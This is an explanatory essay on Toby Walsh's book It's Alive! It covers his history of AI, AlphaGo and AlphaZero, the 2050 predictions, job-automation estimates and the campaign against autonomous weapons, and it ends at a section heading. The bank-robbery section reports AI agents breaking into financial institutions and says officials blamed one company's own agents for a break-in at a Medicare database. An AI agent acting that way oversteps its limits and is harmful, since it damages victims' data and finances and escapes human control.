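# Toby Walsh's "It's Alive!" ("Android Dreams") and its account of AI's future

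## The book, its history of AI and its reviews

*It's Alive!*, by Toby Walsh, is a popular history and forecast of artificial intelligence (AI), the field that tries to build machines that can do things people need intelligence to do. When the book came out in 2017, Walsh was Professor of Artificial Intelligence at the University of New South Wales and led a research group at Data61, an Australian information technology research centre. He had held research posts across Europe, won the Humboldt research award, and led a petition against autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision.

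The book has three English titles. La Trobe University Press and Black Inc. released it in Australia on 31 July 2017 as *It's Alive! Artificial Intelligence from the Logic Piano to Killer Robots*. Hurst published it in Britain on 7 September 2017 as *Android Dreams*, and Prometheus Books published it in the United States on 20 February 2018 as *Machines That Think*.

Walsh divided the book's seven chapters into past, present and future. "The AI dream" and "Measuring AI" cover the past, "The state of AI today", "The limits of AI" and "The impact of AI" cover the present, and "Technological change" and "Ten predictions" cover the future. In the German edition, *It's Alive* (2018), the ten predictions for 2050 take up about 20 of 300 pages (281 to 300), while the chapters on limits and impact take up about 130. Although the publishers advertised the predictions, most of the book explains how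 AI works, where it fails and what it does to society.

### Reasoning as calculation

Walsh dates AI proper from 1956 but starts his history more than two thousand years earlier, with Aristotle, because people have often taken logic as a model of thinking. In formal logic, an argument's validity depends on its form. If all A are B, and all B are C, then all A are C, whatever the letters stand for. Someone who knows nothing about the subject can check such an argument, and in principle a machine can too.

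Ramon Llull, a thirteenth-century Catalan poet and theologian, devised a primitive logic meant to generate mechanically every possible truth about a subject. Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz, who probably knew Llull's work, took up the idea four centuries later. He wanted an "alphabet of human thought" with one symbol for each fundamental concept, so that two people in a dispute could say "Let us calculate" and see who was right. Thomas Hobbes had already written that to reason is the same as to add or subtract.

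Walsh applies this to computers. He argues that although a computer only manipulates symbols, it can derive new concepts if those symbols stand for fundamental ones, and that this is the kind of reasoning humans do. The argument depends on having symbols for the fundamental concepts, but nobody has ever completed Leibniz's alphabet, and the programs that eventually learned to handle language did so without one. They use examples to work out a long list of numbers for each word or piece of a word, without anyone specifying which concepts are fundamental.

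René Descartes is an awkward fit in Walsh's history of AI, where he appears as a source of trouble for the idea of thinking machines. "I think therefore I am" ties thought to existence, and machines do not exist in the way people do. They lack emotions, ethics, consciousness and creativity, and critics have used each lack to argue that machines cannot think.

It was George Boole who found the arithmetic. Boole taught himself mathematics, ran a school, and in 1849 became the first professor of mathematics at Queen's College, Cork. His algebra uses two values, 1 for true and 0 for false. Take any object, and write a = 1 if it is an A and a = 0 if it is not, with b and c for B and C in the same way. "All A are B" becomes a(1 − b) = 0, since that product equals 1 only for an object that is an A without being a B. "All B are C" becomes b(1 − c) = 0. Because b and (1 − b) add up to 1,

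a(1 − c) = ab(1 − c) + a(1 − b)(1 − c).

Each product on the right contains a factor that the premises have set to zero. So a(1 − c) = 0, which is the equation for "all A are C", and a piece of Aristotle's logic has been derived by algebra. Boole also hoped that his main work, *An Investigation of the Laws of Thought*, would help explain the human mind, but Walsh says Boole never fully realised this ambition.

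Boole also had no machine. Two years before his death, Boole met Charles Babbage, who had designed one, the Analytical Engine, but never finished it. It was to take its instructions from punched cards. The Engine interests Walsh because its user could have changed the program, and the same freedom lets a phone serve as a camera, a calculator and a map. He adds that a program is itself data, so a computer, which can alter data, can alter its own program. He uses this to explain to lay readers how a machine might learn.

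Ada Lovelace, who worked with Babbage, wrote what most historians call the first computer program. She also saw that the engine might handle things other than numbers and might compose music. Yet she denied that it could ever be creative, writing that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything". Walsh dwells on this denial. The first person to think seriously about programming a computer was also one of the first sceptics about AI, and people in every generation since have repeated her objection that a machine does only what people know how to order it to do.

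The logic piano in the book's subtitle does a small part of what Leibniz had asked for. William Stanley Jevons, an English economist and logician, invented it in 1870 to help teach logic, and the original is in the Museum of the History of Science in Oxford. It handles up to four terms. The user enters a premise on a keyboard, and the mechanism removes from the display every combination of terms that the premise rules out.

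For example, with three terms (A, B and C), there are eight combinations, because anything either is or is not each of them. In the table, a lowercase letter means "not", so A b C describes something that is an A and a C but not a B.

| Combination | "All A are B" | "All B are C" | Left on display |
|---|---|---|---|
| A B C | allows it | allows it | yes |
| A B c | allows it | strikes it out | no |
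| A b C | strikes it out | allows it | no |
| A b c | strikes it out | allows it | no |
| a B C | allows it | allows it | yes |
| a B c | allows it | strikes it out | no |
| a b C | allows it | allows it | yes |
| a b c | allows it | allows it | yes |

The machine leaves four combinations, without needing any information about what A stands for. The only one that contains A also contains C, so the user can read off that all A are C.

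Jevons claimed that his mechanism was capable of "replacing for the most part the action of thought" in logical deduction. This was somewhat overstated, because a person still had to turn ordinary sentences into terms, decide which premises to enter, and read the conclusion off the display. The method also becomes impractical as terms are added, because each one doubles the number of combinations. Four terms give 16, ten give 1,024 and thirty give more than a billion. A lot of later AI research has gone into finding answers without checking every case.

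Two dates in this chapter are wrong, though neither error affects the argument. Walsh puts Aristotle's founding of logic in the third century BC, but Aristotle died in 322 BC, in the fourth century. He also places Jevons "in the eighteenth century", in the same paragraph as the date 1870. The German and Polish translators corrected Jevons's century to the nineteenth but left Aristotle's unchanged.

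A more serious difficulty came in the twentieth century. As Walsh tells it in the Polish edition, *To żyje!* (2018), Bertrand Russell had found a contradiction in set theory, which mathematicians wanted to use as the foundation for the rest of mathematics. The set of all sets that do not contain themselves would contain itself if and only if it did not. David Hilbert proposed to rebuild mathematics on a small number of basic facts and prove that no such contradiction could arise. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed that this was impossible by proving that any consistent set of rules rich enough to describe the whole numbers leaves some mathematical truths unprovable.

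Walsh treats Gödel's result as a deep philosophical challenge to thinking machines, since no one can give a computer exact rules that yield all of mathematics. The challenge is narrower than it sounds, because a human mathematician who works from fixed axioms faces the same limit, and a machine can prove many theorems even if it cannot prove them all.

Alan Turing described a general model of a computer, a single machine that can carry out any program, before anyone had built one. In 1950, in the philosophical journal *Mind*, he tried to answer the main objections to thinking machines, including Lovelace's. Six years later, John McCarthy proposed the name "artificial intelligence" at a summer meeting at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. Walsh does not much like the name because intelligence is poorly defined and "artificial" sounds unflattering.

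This line from Aristotle to Turing is sound as a history of the computer, but it covers only part of AI. According to *Portland Book Review*, Walsh sorts researchers in his middle chapters into four overlapping groups, which he calls the learners, the reasoners, the roboticists and the linguists. Leibniz and Boole were forerunners of the reasoners. The programs that made news in 2016 and 2017 came mainly from the learners, whose methods draw more on statistics and rough imitations of nerve cells than on the syllogism.

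### Too much too soon, too little later

Walsh opens his prologue with Turing's 1950 prediction that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. In 2000, many people would still have disputed the idea that machines could think. Walsh hopes that his own picture of the future is broadly right but is certain that some of the details are wrong.

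Walsh argues that people, especially those outside the field, overestimate what AI can do now and will do soon, and that everyone underestimates the long-run effects of a technology. He points to the smartphone, which had existed for about ten years, and the internet, which had been in wide use for about twenty. Both had changed daily life more than their first users expected. Because technologies build on one another, he argues, the next twenty years may well bring more change than the last twenty. He adds that humans evolved to deal with immediate dangers and are bad at imagining compound growth.

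Others had said much the same about technology in general. The thesis is hard to refute as it stands, because someone who expects a great deal may be wrong about next year and right about the next generation. Testing it requires a particular ability and a date.

Walsh's evidence about the short run is the gap between what the programs of his day could do and what people imagined when they saw them. He called the AI of 2017 an "idiot savant" because it did one task very well and nothing else. Human-level AI would match people across the whole range of intellectual tasks, and superintelligence would far surpass the best human minds at nearly all of them. The warnings from Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking that Walsh quotes in the prologue are about superintelligence.

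Walsh also argues in the prologue that AI, like most technologies, is morally neutral and can lead to good or harm. "Society must choose which path to take," he writes, in a line Maria Temming quotes in *Science News*. In particular, society must choose which decisions to give to machines. Walsh wants it to hand over few, even where machines would decide better.

That last piece of advice does not follow from neutrality. If only the results mattered, whoever or whatever decides better should make the decision. Walsh needs a further reason, perhaps that a person should remain answerable for the outcome, but he offers none in the prologue. André Dao challenges the idea of neutrality itself in *A worse world* (2025), a review of Walsh's later book *The Shortest History of AI*. He objects that AI is not "a mere tool", because the companies and societies that develop it shape what it becomes.

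### The Go program and the game of chess

The idiot savant in the prologue is a program that plays the board game Go. In March 2016, AlphaGo, developed by Google's subsidiary DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Walsh explained how in an article that month, *AI has beaten us at Go. So what next for humanity?*, which the Australian science agency CSIRO also published on its blog.

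A chess player has about 20 possible moves at each turn and a Go player about 200. Seeing who is ahead is also much harder in Go, because all the stones are alike, while in chess adding up the value of the pieces gives a fair first estimate. AlphaGo dealt with the number of moves by exploring a random sample of them. It judged positions with deep learning, a method in which a network of simple units adjusts itself to examples. The network learned first from a large database of past games, then from millions of games that the program played against itself.

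Walsh argues that spectators who saw this wrongly supposed that the program could take on other tasks that need intelligence. It could not even play chess. The editions differ on how much work it would have taken to teach it. In the German text, someone would have to rewrite the program completely, while in the Polish text, another game would take considerable human effort. The 2016 article supports the milder Polish version. In it, Walsh wrote that getting AlphaGo to play chess well would take "a significant human effort". He was answering the claim that AlphaGo's methods were general.

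The test came in December 2017, four months after the Australian edition, when David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind described AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that used no human games. They gave it the rules of chess and let it play against itself, starting from random moves. Within a day it was strong enough to win 28 and draw 72 of 100 games against Stockfish, a program that, according to *Plus* magazine, could beat any human player. AlphaZero also mastered Go and shogi, the Japanese relative of chess, by the same method.

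Walsh was wrong about the effort needed to move from Go to chess. Once DeepMind had the method, it only had to encode the rules of the new game and run the training again. DeepMind was right about the method's generality, a question Walsh had raised himself. Walsh's point about narrowness still held for the trained players, though. Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game, and the one trained on Go could not play chess, so each player was as much of an idiot savant as AlphaGo.

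By 2026, "idiot savant" no longer described the leading systems. A single general-purpose model translates, writes software, proves theorems and discusses case law, all with one set of learned numbers. It can explain the rules of chess, play a game, and write a separate program that plays far better than it does. Whether this is human-level AI depends on how strictly one reads "the whole range" in the definition.

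Walsh drew a second lesson from AlphaGo, that it had no desires and would not one day get bored with Go and try poker. A reader commenting on the article on CSIRO's blog agreed, but added that the programmers might do so.

### What reviewers made of it

Reviewers liked the book. In the trade magazine *Books+Publishing*, the Melbourne bookseller Chris Saliba praised its "clear and refreshingly non-technical language" and called it nuanced and thoughtful. In a longer review in July 2017, Saliba found the pages on automated warfare "genuinely scary". Temming recommended the book to anyone who had heard the hype and wanted a critical assessment. She liked the endnotes and the stories from Walsh's own life, and noted his "absolute, unapologetic love of puns".

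In Britain, Michael Brooks chose the book for the *New Statesman*'s *Books of the year 2017*. In a single paragraph, he calls it "sober, thoughtful and fascinating" and its conclusions sensible, without saying what they are. The publisher, Hurst, quotes the *Financial Times* as finding "a persuasive case" that AI will eventually matter as much as the Industrial Revolution. Publishers choose favourable quotations, so they are poor evidence of a reviewer's overall opinion.

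The blogger Donald Clark discussed the book's argument in more depth than most reviewers. In *Is there one book you'd recommend as an introduction to AI?* (2017), he recommended Walsh's book over Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which he thought was dense and needed an editor. Clark accepted the "idiot savant" description and the view that people expect too much of AI soon and too little later, but he offered no evidence of his own for either. He also enjoyed Walsh's attack on a famous estimate of the jobs at risk from automation.

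The other reviewers didn't either. They judged whether Walsh was clear, fair and well informed, and took his arguments as he gave them. None of them asked how much work it would take to adapt a Go program to play chess, although Brooks wrote only two weeks before AlphaZero appeared.

The complaints came from ordinary readers on Goodreads, a site where members post their own reviews. One reader of the American edition found the AlphaGo example repetitive and said that Walsh drew up lists and conclusions "without exploring obvious counterpoints". Another thought the predictions were the weakest chapter, because most of them were self-evident, and wanted far more on whether machines can reach human intelligence at all. A reader of the Australian edition thought it naive to expect the world's governments to agree on what is best for their people. That objection challenges the book's central claim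 that "society must choose", which assumes that there is someone to make the choice.

In June 2025 one of these readers, a reviewer on Goodreads, gave a chatbot the sample questions that Walsh had used to show how hard language is for machines, and it answered them all. By this reader's account, Walsh had said that such ability could take decades, and it had taken about eight years. This was one person's informal trial, but it provides a specific ability and a date, which the prologue's thesis lacks. Walsh had warned the public against expecting too much too soon, but he underestimated how quickly machines would learn to handle language.

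## The ten predictions for 2050

Walsh closes the book with ten short scenes from daily life in 2050, each based on a forecast. Building a working machine can settle the forecasts about what machines will be able to do, but not the ones about what people will buy and get used to, or what the law will allow.

| Forecast for 2050 | Kind | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The law bans humans from driving | Law | No country has such a ban; driverless taxis serve 14 US cities |
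| An AI doctor checks you every day | Adoption | Watches, phones and even toilets collect health data; a daily machine check-up is not normal care |
| Marilyn Monroe is back in films | Capability, adoption | A talking Monroe avatar exists, but no interactive feature film |
| Computers hire and fire | Adoption, law | Software screens applicants; European law limits fully automatic decisions |
| You talk to rooms | Adoption | Available before the book came out |
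| A robot robs a bank | Capability | Happened in 2026, with people directing the software |
| A robot team beats the football world champions | Capability | Far off |
| Ships, planes and trains cross the globe without crews | Capability, law | Some trains do; airliners still carry pilots |
| TV news is made without humans | Adoption | Synthetic presenters exist; people still report and edit |
| Chatbots speak for the dead | Capability, adoption | On sale, though not yet common |

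The football prediction is the easiest to judge right or wrong, because a match has a score and the prediction has a deadline. RoboCup, an international robotics competition, set the same goal for 2050 two decades before Walsh wrote. Robots are still far from that goal. When teams of humanoid robots played three-a-side without human control in Beijing in June 2025, staff carried some of the fallen robots off on stretchers.

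Walsh's prediction that people would talk to rooms was almost certain to come true. He expected people to ask a room who had won the football, and a device there, perhaps the fridge, to recognise their voices and answer. Google's home speaker could already tell its users apart by voice in April 2017, three months before the book's Australian edition appeared.

Several of the other predictions have partly come true. Rio Tinto, a mining company, has run freight trains without drivers in Western Australia since 2018. That year China's state news agency, Xinhua, showed a synthetic newsreader, but journalists wrote the text it read. Walsh predicted that Marilyn Monroe would appear in films whose story depends on what the viewer does or says. The Monroe avatar that Soul Machines demonstrated in 2024 could hold a conversation, which is one of the things such a film would need.

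On health, the NZ Herald quotes Walsh as expecting toilets to analyse urine and stools, and phones to take regular selfies and check them for melanomas. Kohler, an American bathroom company, began selling a camera for the toilet bowl in 2025, but the forecast also depends on whether many people want one.

### A ban on driving

Walsh bases his case for the ban on road deaths. In passages the NZ Herald quotes, he puts them at more than a million a year worldwide and about 33,000 in the United States, and remarks that people would demand action if a full Boeing 747 crashed every week. The comparison is fair, since 33,000 a year is about 635 a week. He blames drivers for about 95 per cent of accidents, because they speed, drink and text, and concludes that roads would be much safer without human drivers.

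The 95 per cent figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because it covers accidents in which a driver did something wrong and leaves out the far more numerous occasions when a driver noticed a hazard and avoided it. A machine has to match people at avoiding hazards too, and it can make mistakes that no person would make. Walsh allowed for some of these problems. He expected self-driving cars to take another 15 to 20 years (2032 to 2037) and called for strict oversight of tests on public roads in the meantime.

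The cars came sooner than that in some places. Waymo, the driverless taxi company that belongs to Google's parent Alphabet, opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September 2026, bringing its total to 14 US cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, Hubbard (2026) uses figures from California's regulator to count 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state that month, or about 357,000 a week. That is less than one ride a week for every hundred of California's some 39 million people.

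Waymo also still relies on people to some extent. Its remote staff helped a car about four times for every 100 rides in the third quarter, and the cars drove nearly half their miles without a passenger. They had 201 collisions in 33.3 million miles, or about six per million, an encouraging figure and the lowest rate in the seven quarters that Hubbard compares. The regulator counts even slight contact as a collision, so the rate is of little use for comparing Waymo with human drivers, whose minor bumps mostly go unreported. Anyone can check the rate because California makes operators report these numbers, which is the sort of oversight Walsh wanted. In August, the state also had to approve Waymo's expansion within its borders.

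The business still loses a lot of money. Alphabet's division for newer ventures, which includes Waymo, took in $372 million in the third quarter of 2026 and lost $2.05 billion, according to *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026).

These figures do not show that a ban on human driving is any closer. Legislators would have to take the right to drive away from millions of voters, most of whom live where no driverless taxis run. Walsh was too cautious about the technology, but the ban he predicted may not come by 2050.

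### A robot robs a bank

Walsh meant software when he wrote "robot" in this forecast. He predicted that AI would break into a bank's computers and that only another AI would be able to keep it out.

The first half of this prediction came true about 24 years early. In October 2026, South Korean officials said that AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, had probably broken into at least seven financial institutions. The break-ins exposed the personal data of at least 68,000 people, according to *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026). *Hackers Used Claude and Grok to Fully Automate Attacks on Banks*, from The Information, describes a group called CyberCartel that used a network of agents against more than 400 financial targets in Latin America.

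In India the attackers took money, usually by altering business records, or the records of who may approve what, so that the bank's ordinary procedures paid out. They seldom attacked the payment software directly. *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that, according to India's computer emergency team, AI tools had cut the time between break-in and final damage from days to a few hours. A second Indian agency put the unauthorised payments in the tens of millions of rupees.

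People chose these targets and presumably kept any money, so the robot was closer to a burglar's tool than to a burglar. The distinction is less clear in another case Smalley reports, in which Australian officials blamed OpenAI's own agents for a break-in at the country's Medicare database and the company apologised to parliament.

The second half of the forecast, that only AI can repel AI, is weaker. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September but found that none of the weaknesses involved was new. It said good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the AI agents are also noisy and therefore easy to detect, at least for now. One of the agency's technology chiefs thinks AI will help attackers more than defenders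 in the short term, because autonomous defensive systems are not mature enough to rely on.

Some evidence supports Walsh. Richard Horne, the agency's head, expects an "unprecedented rise" in incidents but also credits AI with finding and fixing flaws faster than ever. Martin notes in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) that the maintainers of Linux, the operating system that runs much of the internet, patched more than a thousand flaws in a single month.

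The FBI's advice falls between the two positions. On 5 December the bureau warned of AI-enabled campaigns against critical infrastructure worldwide and named financial services among the targets of ARTEX, an automated hacking tool, as Skinner (2026) reported in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*. It wants organisations to contain such attacks automatically, because people react too slowly, but to have a human approve payments, according to Constantin (2026) in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*. The Indian cases suggest that the person approving a payment must check it against a separate source, such as a telephone call to the supplier, because they will approve a fraudulent payment if the attacker has already changed the record they check.

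### Computers that hire and fire

The forecast about hiring is milder than its headline. In the NZ Herald's account, a person still makes the final decision to hire or dismiss, while the computer matches applicants to jobs, draws up schedules, approves holidays and rewards performance. Walsh thought that some of this might be happening already. He argued that people already trust computers to find them a spouse, and that matching people with jobs may be easier. But dating sites suggest matches and leave the choice to their customers, so the comparison only supports using a computer to draw up a shortlist.

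Walsh advises keeping some decisions from machines even where they decide better. If the hiring program really does judge applicants better, following that advice will lose some good candidates the job. But hiring also offers a reason to follow it that the book's prologue does not give. A biased program that hundreds of firms have bought can shut the same person out of all of them, while a biased manager harms only the applicants to one firm. Derek Mobley, an American who says he applied for more than a hundred jobs through the software company Workday's system and got none, has sued the company on roughly those grounds. In May 2025 a federal judge let his age-discrimination claim go ahead on behalf of other applicants as well.

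European law already partly matches Walsh's position. Since 2018, the EU's data protection regulation has given people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions made by a machine alone. An employer might try to avoid this rule by having someone click "approve". The EU's highest court made that harder in 2023, when it ruled that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

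The EU's AI Act goes further and classes software for recruitment, promotion and dismissal as high-risk, so its makers must test it, document it and let people oversee it. Those duties do not yet apply, because an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026). New York City has required a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools since 2023 but still lets employers use them.

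These laws regulate the use of computers in hiring without forbidding it. Even the right to a human decision has exceptions, so no legislature has yet fully adopted Walsh's principle.

### Chatbots of the dead

Walsh expected people to leave behind chatbots that talk like them. He asked whose consent such a program needs, and whether those who talk to it have a right to know what it is. Eugenia Kuyda, a software entrepreneur, had already built such a chatbot in 2016 from the text messages of a friend, Roman Mazurenko, who had died in a road accident.

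Companies now sell the same thing, but they handle consent differently. HereAfter AI interviews its customers while they are alive, so the person whom the chatbot imitates has agreed to it. Project December lets a customer describe a dead person and supply a sample of that person's writing, and the dead person may never have heard of the service. The app 2wai, which appeared in 2025, advertised an avatar of a relative made from a few minutes of video.

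The law offers the dead little protection. The EU's data protection regulation does not cover them and leaves the matter to member states. California requires permission from the heirs for some digital replicas, but only of people whose name or likeness had commercial value, which excludes most people.

Disclosure is simpler, at least between the company and its customer, because someone who pays for a chatbot of a dead parent knows what it is. Since January 2026, California has also required companion chatbot operators to tell users that they are talking to a machine if those users might otherwise be misled.

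A case in Arizona shows why disclosing the use of AI does not settle the issue. In May 2025 the family of Christopher Pelkey, who had been shot dead, played an AI video in court in which his likeness addressed the killer and spoke of forgiveness. The video included a statement that it was AI, so it deceived nobody. But his sister had written the words, and nobody could ask Pelkey whether he agreed with them.

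### The 47 per cent estimate

Walsh does not say in any of the ten scenes how many people will still have work. The best-known figure on this is from Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University, who estimated in 2013 that 47 per cent of US employment was at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. Walsh attacks this estimate in the book.

Frey and Osborne began with a workshop where experts labelled 70 occupations by hand, 37 as automatable and 33 as not. They trained a program on those labels, using a US government database of the skills each occupation needs, and then used it to estimate the probability that each of 702 occupations could be automated. They called occupations above 70 per cent "high risk" and added up the workers in them.

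The program reproduced the experts' labels well. Walsh, in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), quotes a sensitivity of 81 per cent and a specificity of 94 per cent. This means the program identified about 30 of the 37 occupations the experts had labelled automatable and wrongly flagged about 2 of the other 33. But these figures only measure agreement with the workshop. As Walsh points out, nobody has a list of the occupations that are actually at risk, so the program would have learned any mistakes the experts made.

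Walsh goes through particular occupations in the book. Frey and Osborne gave bicycle repairers a 94 per cent probability of automation, but the work involves handling small, worn parts on machines that all differ, and it pays too little to justify an expensive robot. Cutting hair requires a steady hand near a moving head. The estimates for this work also look inconsistent, since Frey and Osborne gave barbers 80 per cent and hairdressers 11 per cent for much the same job.

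The program also gave waiters a 94 per cent chance of being automated, although the experts at the workshop had thought the job safe. The Oxford Martin School's *Automation and the future of work*, a defence of the estimate, says the program "was proven right" when Eatsa, a chain of restaurants without waiters, opened. This is weak evidence, because New York already had restaurants in 1912 where customers took their food from coin-operated compartments, and other restaurants went on employing waiters. Eatsa closed its last restaurants in 2019. A machine can carry plates, but many people who eat out are paying for someone to look after them.

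Other economists reached far lower totals. One group accounted for differences in tasks between people with the same job title, and put only 9 per cent of US workers at high risk. Stephany and Lorenz (2021), in *The Future of Employment Revisited*, think that the choice of statistical model matters more than the variety of tasks. If six in ten experts think a job will disappear, a yes-or-no label rounds this up to "yes", while a model that works with fractions keeps it at 0.6, below the 70 per cent threshold for high risk. When Stephany and Lorenz put the opinions of 35 experts on Austrian occupations through both kinds of model, the yes-or-no kind gave a much higher share of jobs at risk, which makes such headline figures a poor guide to policy.

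Coelli and Borland (2019) compared the estimate with six years of events and called its predictions "anything but accurate". Six years was early to judge a forecast for one or two decades, but it was long enough to say that nowhere near half of all jobs were disappearing.

### What experts and readers expected in 2017

Walsh suspected that the workshop had labelled too many occupations as automatable, so he asked far more people about the same 70 occupations. Between 20 January and 5 February 2017, 200 authors from two AI conferences, 101 robotics specialists and 548 readers of the news site The Conversation answered his questionnaire, though the count of occupations includes only 473 of the readers. He also asked when there would be a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of a computer that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person.

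| | Robotics experts | AI experts | Readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupations at risk within two decades, of 70 (mean) | 29.0 | 31.1 | 36.5 |
| The same (median) | 29 | 33 | 37 |
| 10 per cent chance of such a computer (median) | 2033 | 2035 | 2026 |
| 50 per cent chance | 2065 | 2061 | 2039 |
| 90 per cent chance | 2118 | 2109 | 2060 |

The two groups of experts did not differ significantly in how many occupations they marked, but both marked clearly fewer than the readers did. Respondents who expected such a computer to arrive later tended to mark fewer occupations. Walsh concluded that society might have more time to prepare than the public feared, and that the public's expectations ought to be dampened.

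The readers' median of 37 matches the workshop's own count, possibly because they came to the questionnaire from an article by Walsh that introduced Frey and Osborne's report. The last year they could choose was 2100, followed by "after 2100" and "never". The latest dates in the table, 2118 and 2109, therefore depend on what year Walsh used for "after 2100", which he does not give.

Walsh later overstated what the median dates in his survey measured. In the magazine Cosmos, he gives 2062 as the experts' median for when machines will match humans "in all of their abilities". His survey had asked when machines would do most professions as well as a typical worker, which is a lower bar than matching all human abilities or reaching human-level AI. In 2021, he wrote in *The World in 2062* that AI was still "a long way from matching human intelligence".

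As of late 2026, the readers' estimate of a 50 per cent chance by 2039 looks better than one in the 2060s. Walsh listed three basic difficulties that robotics and AI still faced in 2017: handling objects, common-sense reasoning and understanding language. General-purpose models have largely overcome the last two. Difficulty handling objects still keeps a great many professions from being automated, so the computer in the question does not exist yet.

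Employment in 2026 shows the same split. In November the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, two American research groups, reported that the country had about 700,000 fewer white-collar jobs than in April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million, according to Axios's *1m+ missing jobs*. They name AI as a possible but unproven cause. Frey and Osborne did expect clerks to lose work, but they also rated waiters and bicycle repairers as highly exposed, and Walsh was right to disagree about the repairers. They gave developers of applications software a risk of only 4 per cent.

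The two groups attributed the shortfall to firms hiring fewer people rather than to layoffs. Neither the workshop's experts nor Walsh's respondents could express this, because they could only mark an occupation as at risk or safe, and an occupation can survive for decades while firms hire fewer and fewer beginners into it.

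## The argument for banning killer robots

Walsh has campaigned harder over the decision to kill than over any other decision he wants to keep from machines. An autonomous weapon chooses its own targets, so a drone that a soldier pilots and fires by remote control doesn't count. In *The rise of the killer robots* (2015), a CNN article that GantNews republished, Walsh gives the example of a Predator drone controlled by a computer program instead of a soldier. He thought this was already technically possible.

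Walsh told reporters in October 2015 that the Terminator, the humanoid killing machine of the films, was "perhaps 50 or so years away", according to a *Guardian* report that AzVision reprinted as *Campaign to Stop Killer Robots warns UN of threat* (2015). He worried instead about "stupid AI", which may work well in a factory but cannot cope with a battlefield, where it would have to tell fighters from civilians.

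### From cheap drones to a ban

Walsh's argument starts with how cheap autonomous weapons would be. In his CNN article, he writes that a crude one could be made with a quadcopter, a smartphone, a gun or small bomb, and someone to write the software. Such a weapon doesn't need sleep, long training or evacuation. Walsh developed the point in his next book, *2062* (2018), in an extract that the Australian Institute of International Affairs published as *Regulating the Third Revolution in Warfare*. He argues that someone who wanted to do great harm used to have to persuade, feed and pay an army, but now one programmer could command thousands of weapons. He therefore calls them weapons of mass destruction.

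If one country builds such weapons, Walsh expects its rivals to race to build better ones. He expects the weapons' capability to grow exponentially until the race ends with something close to the Terminator. In *Beware the Killer Robots* (2017) he says that the race has begun, and cites an $18 billion American weapons programme, mostly for autonomous weapons, but one country's budget is weak evidence of a race between countries.

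A ban could stop this, preferably if adopted before armies come to rely on the weapons. Walsh's favourite precedent is the 1995 protocol against blinding lasers. In a *New York Times* interview that the NZ Herald reprinted in 2019, he says that shortly before the ban, a Chinese and an American company had announced plans to sell such lasers, but neither sold them.

### Schwarzenegger's law

Walsh named the exponential step "Schwarzenegger's law", after the actor who played the Terminator, and modelled it on Moore's law. Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, a 32-fold increase in ten years. (In his CNN article, Walsh mistakenly has the chips doubling "in size".) Anyone can check Moore's law by counting transistors.

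Walsh's law has no such unit. The book predicts "exponential growth in the capabilities of autonomous weapons" (quoted in *Science News*), but capability could mean range, accuracy or the number of drones one person can direct, and these need not grow together. The only evidence in the CNN article is Moore's law and the falling price of drones. Cheaper drones will spread further, but they won't necessarily get better at finding the right target. Walsh is much more sceptical when other people predict exponential growth in machine intelligence.

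The case for a ban doesn't depend on AI's capability growing exponentially. Walsh made it in 2017 without that claim, and a crude weapon is frightening enough if anyone can buy it. Exponential growth would also undermine another of his arguments, that machines would kill more civilians than human pilots do. He cites leaked documents on an American operation in which, over five months, nearly nine in ten of the people killed by drones were not the intended targets, and he expects a computer to do worse. But those drones had human pilots, so the figure is weak evidence about machines. In the same article, Walsh concedes that he expects machines to equal or surpass human pilots eventually, and exponential growth would make that happen sooner.

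### The open letter of July 2015

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, had the idea for the letter that made the argument famous, according to GBH's *Researchers warn against autonomous weapons arms race* (2015). The Future of Life Institute, which works on large-scale risks from technology, organised the letter, and its co-founder Max Tegmark asked Walsh to help circulate it. Russell and Walsh announced the letter at an AI conference in Buenos Aires on 28 July 2015.

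The four-paragraph text, which the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2015) has republished, says autonomous weapons are "years, not decades" away. It predicts that they will become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", cheap enough for every significant military power to mass-produce and sure to reach terrorists and dictators. The signatories also admit to a professional motive, since a public backlash against AI weapons could hurt the rest of their field. They ask for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control" but do not define "offensive" or "meaningful".

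More than 1,500 AI and robotics researchers had signed the letter by its release, according to Communications of the ACM. A day later Tegmark (2015), in *Open letter on AI weapons*, counted over 1,700 researchers and 11,000 other people. By 15 January 2016 there were 3,037 researchers and more than 17,000 others, according to an update to Stop Killer Robots' *Artificial intelligence experts call for ban* (2015). Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, signed with 21 of his staff, and so did Musk, Hawking and the linguist Noam Chomsky. The researchers' signatures are good evidence that the weapons were technically close, but weaker evidence that a treaty would work, since that is not a question about AI.

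In 2017, Walsh organised a second letter, this time from 116 founders of robotics and AI companies in 26 countries, according to the University of New South Wales press release *Killer robots*.

### Galliott's four objections

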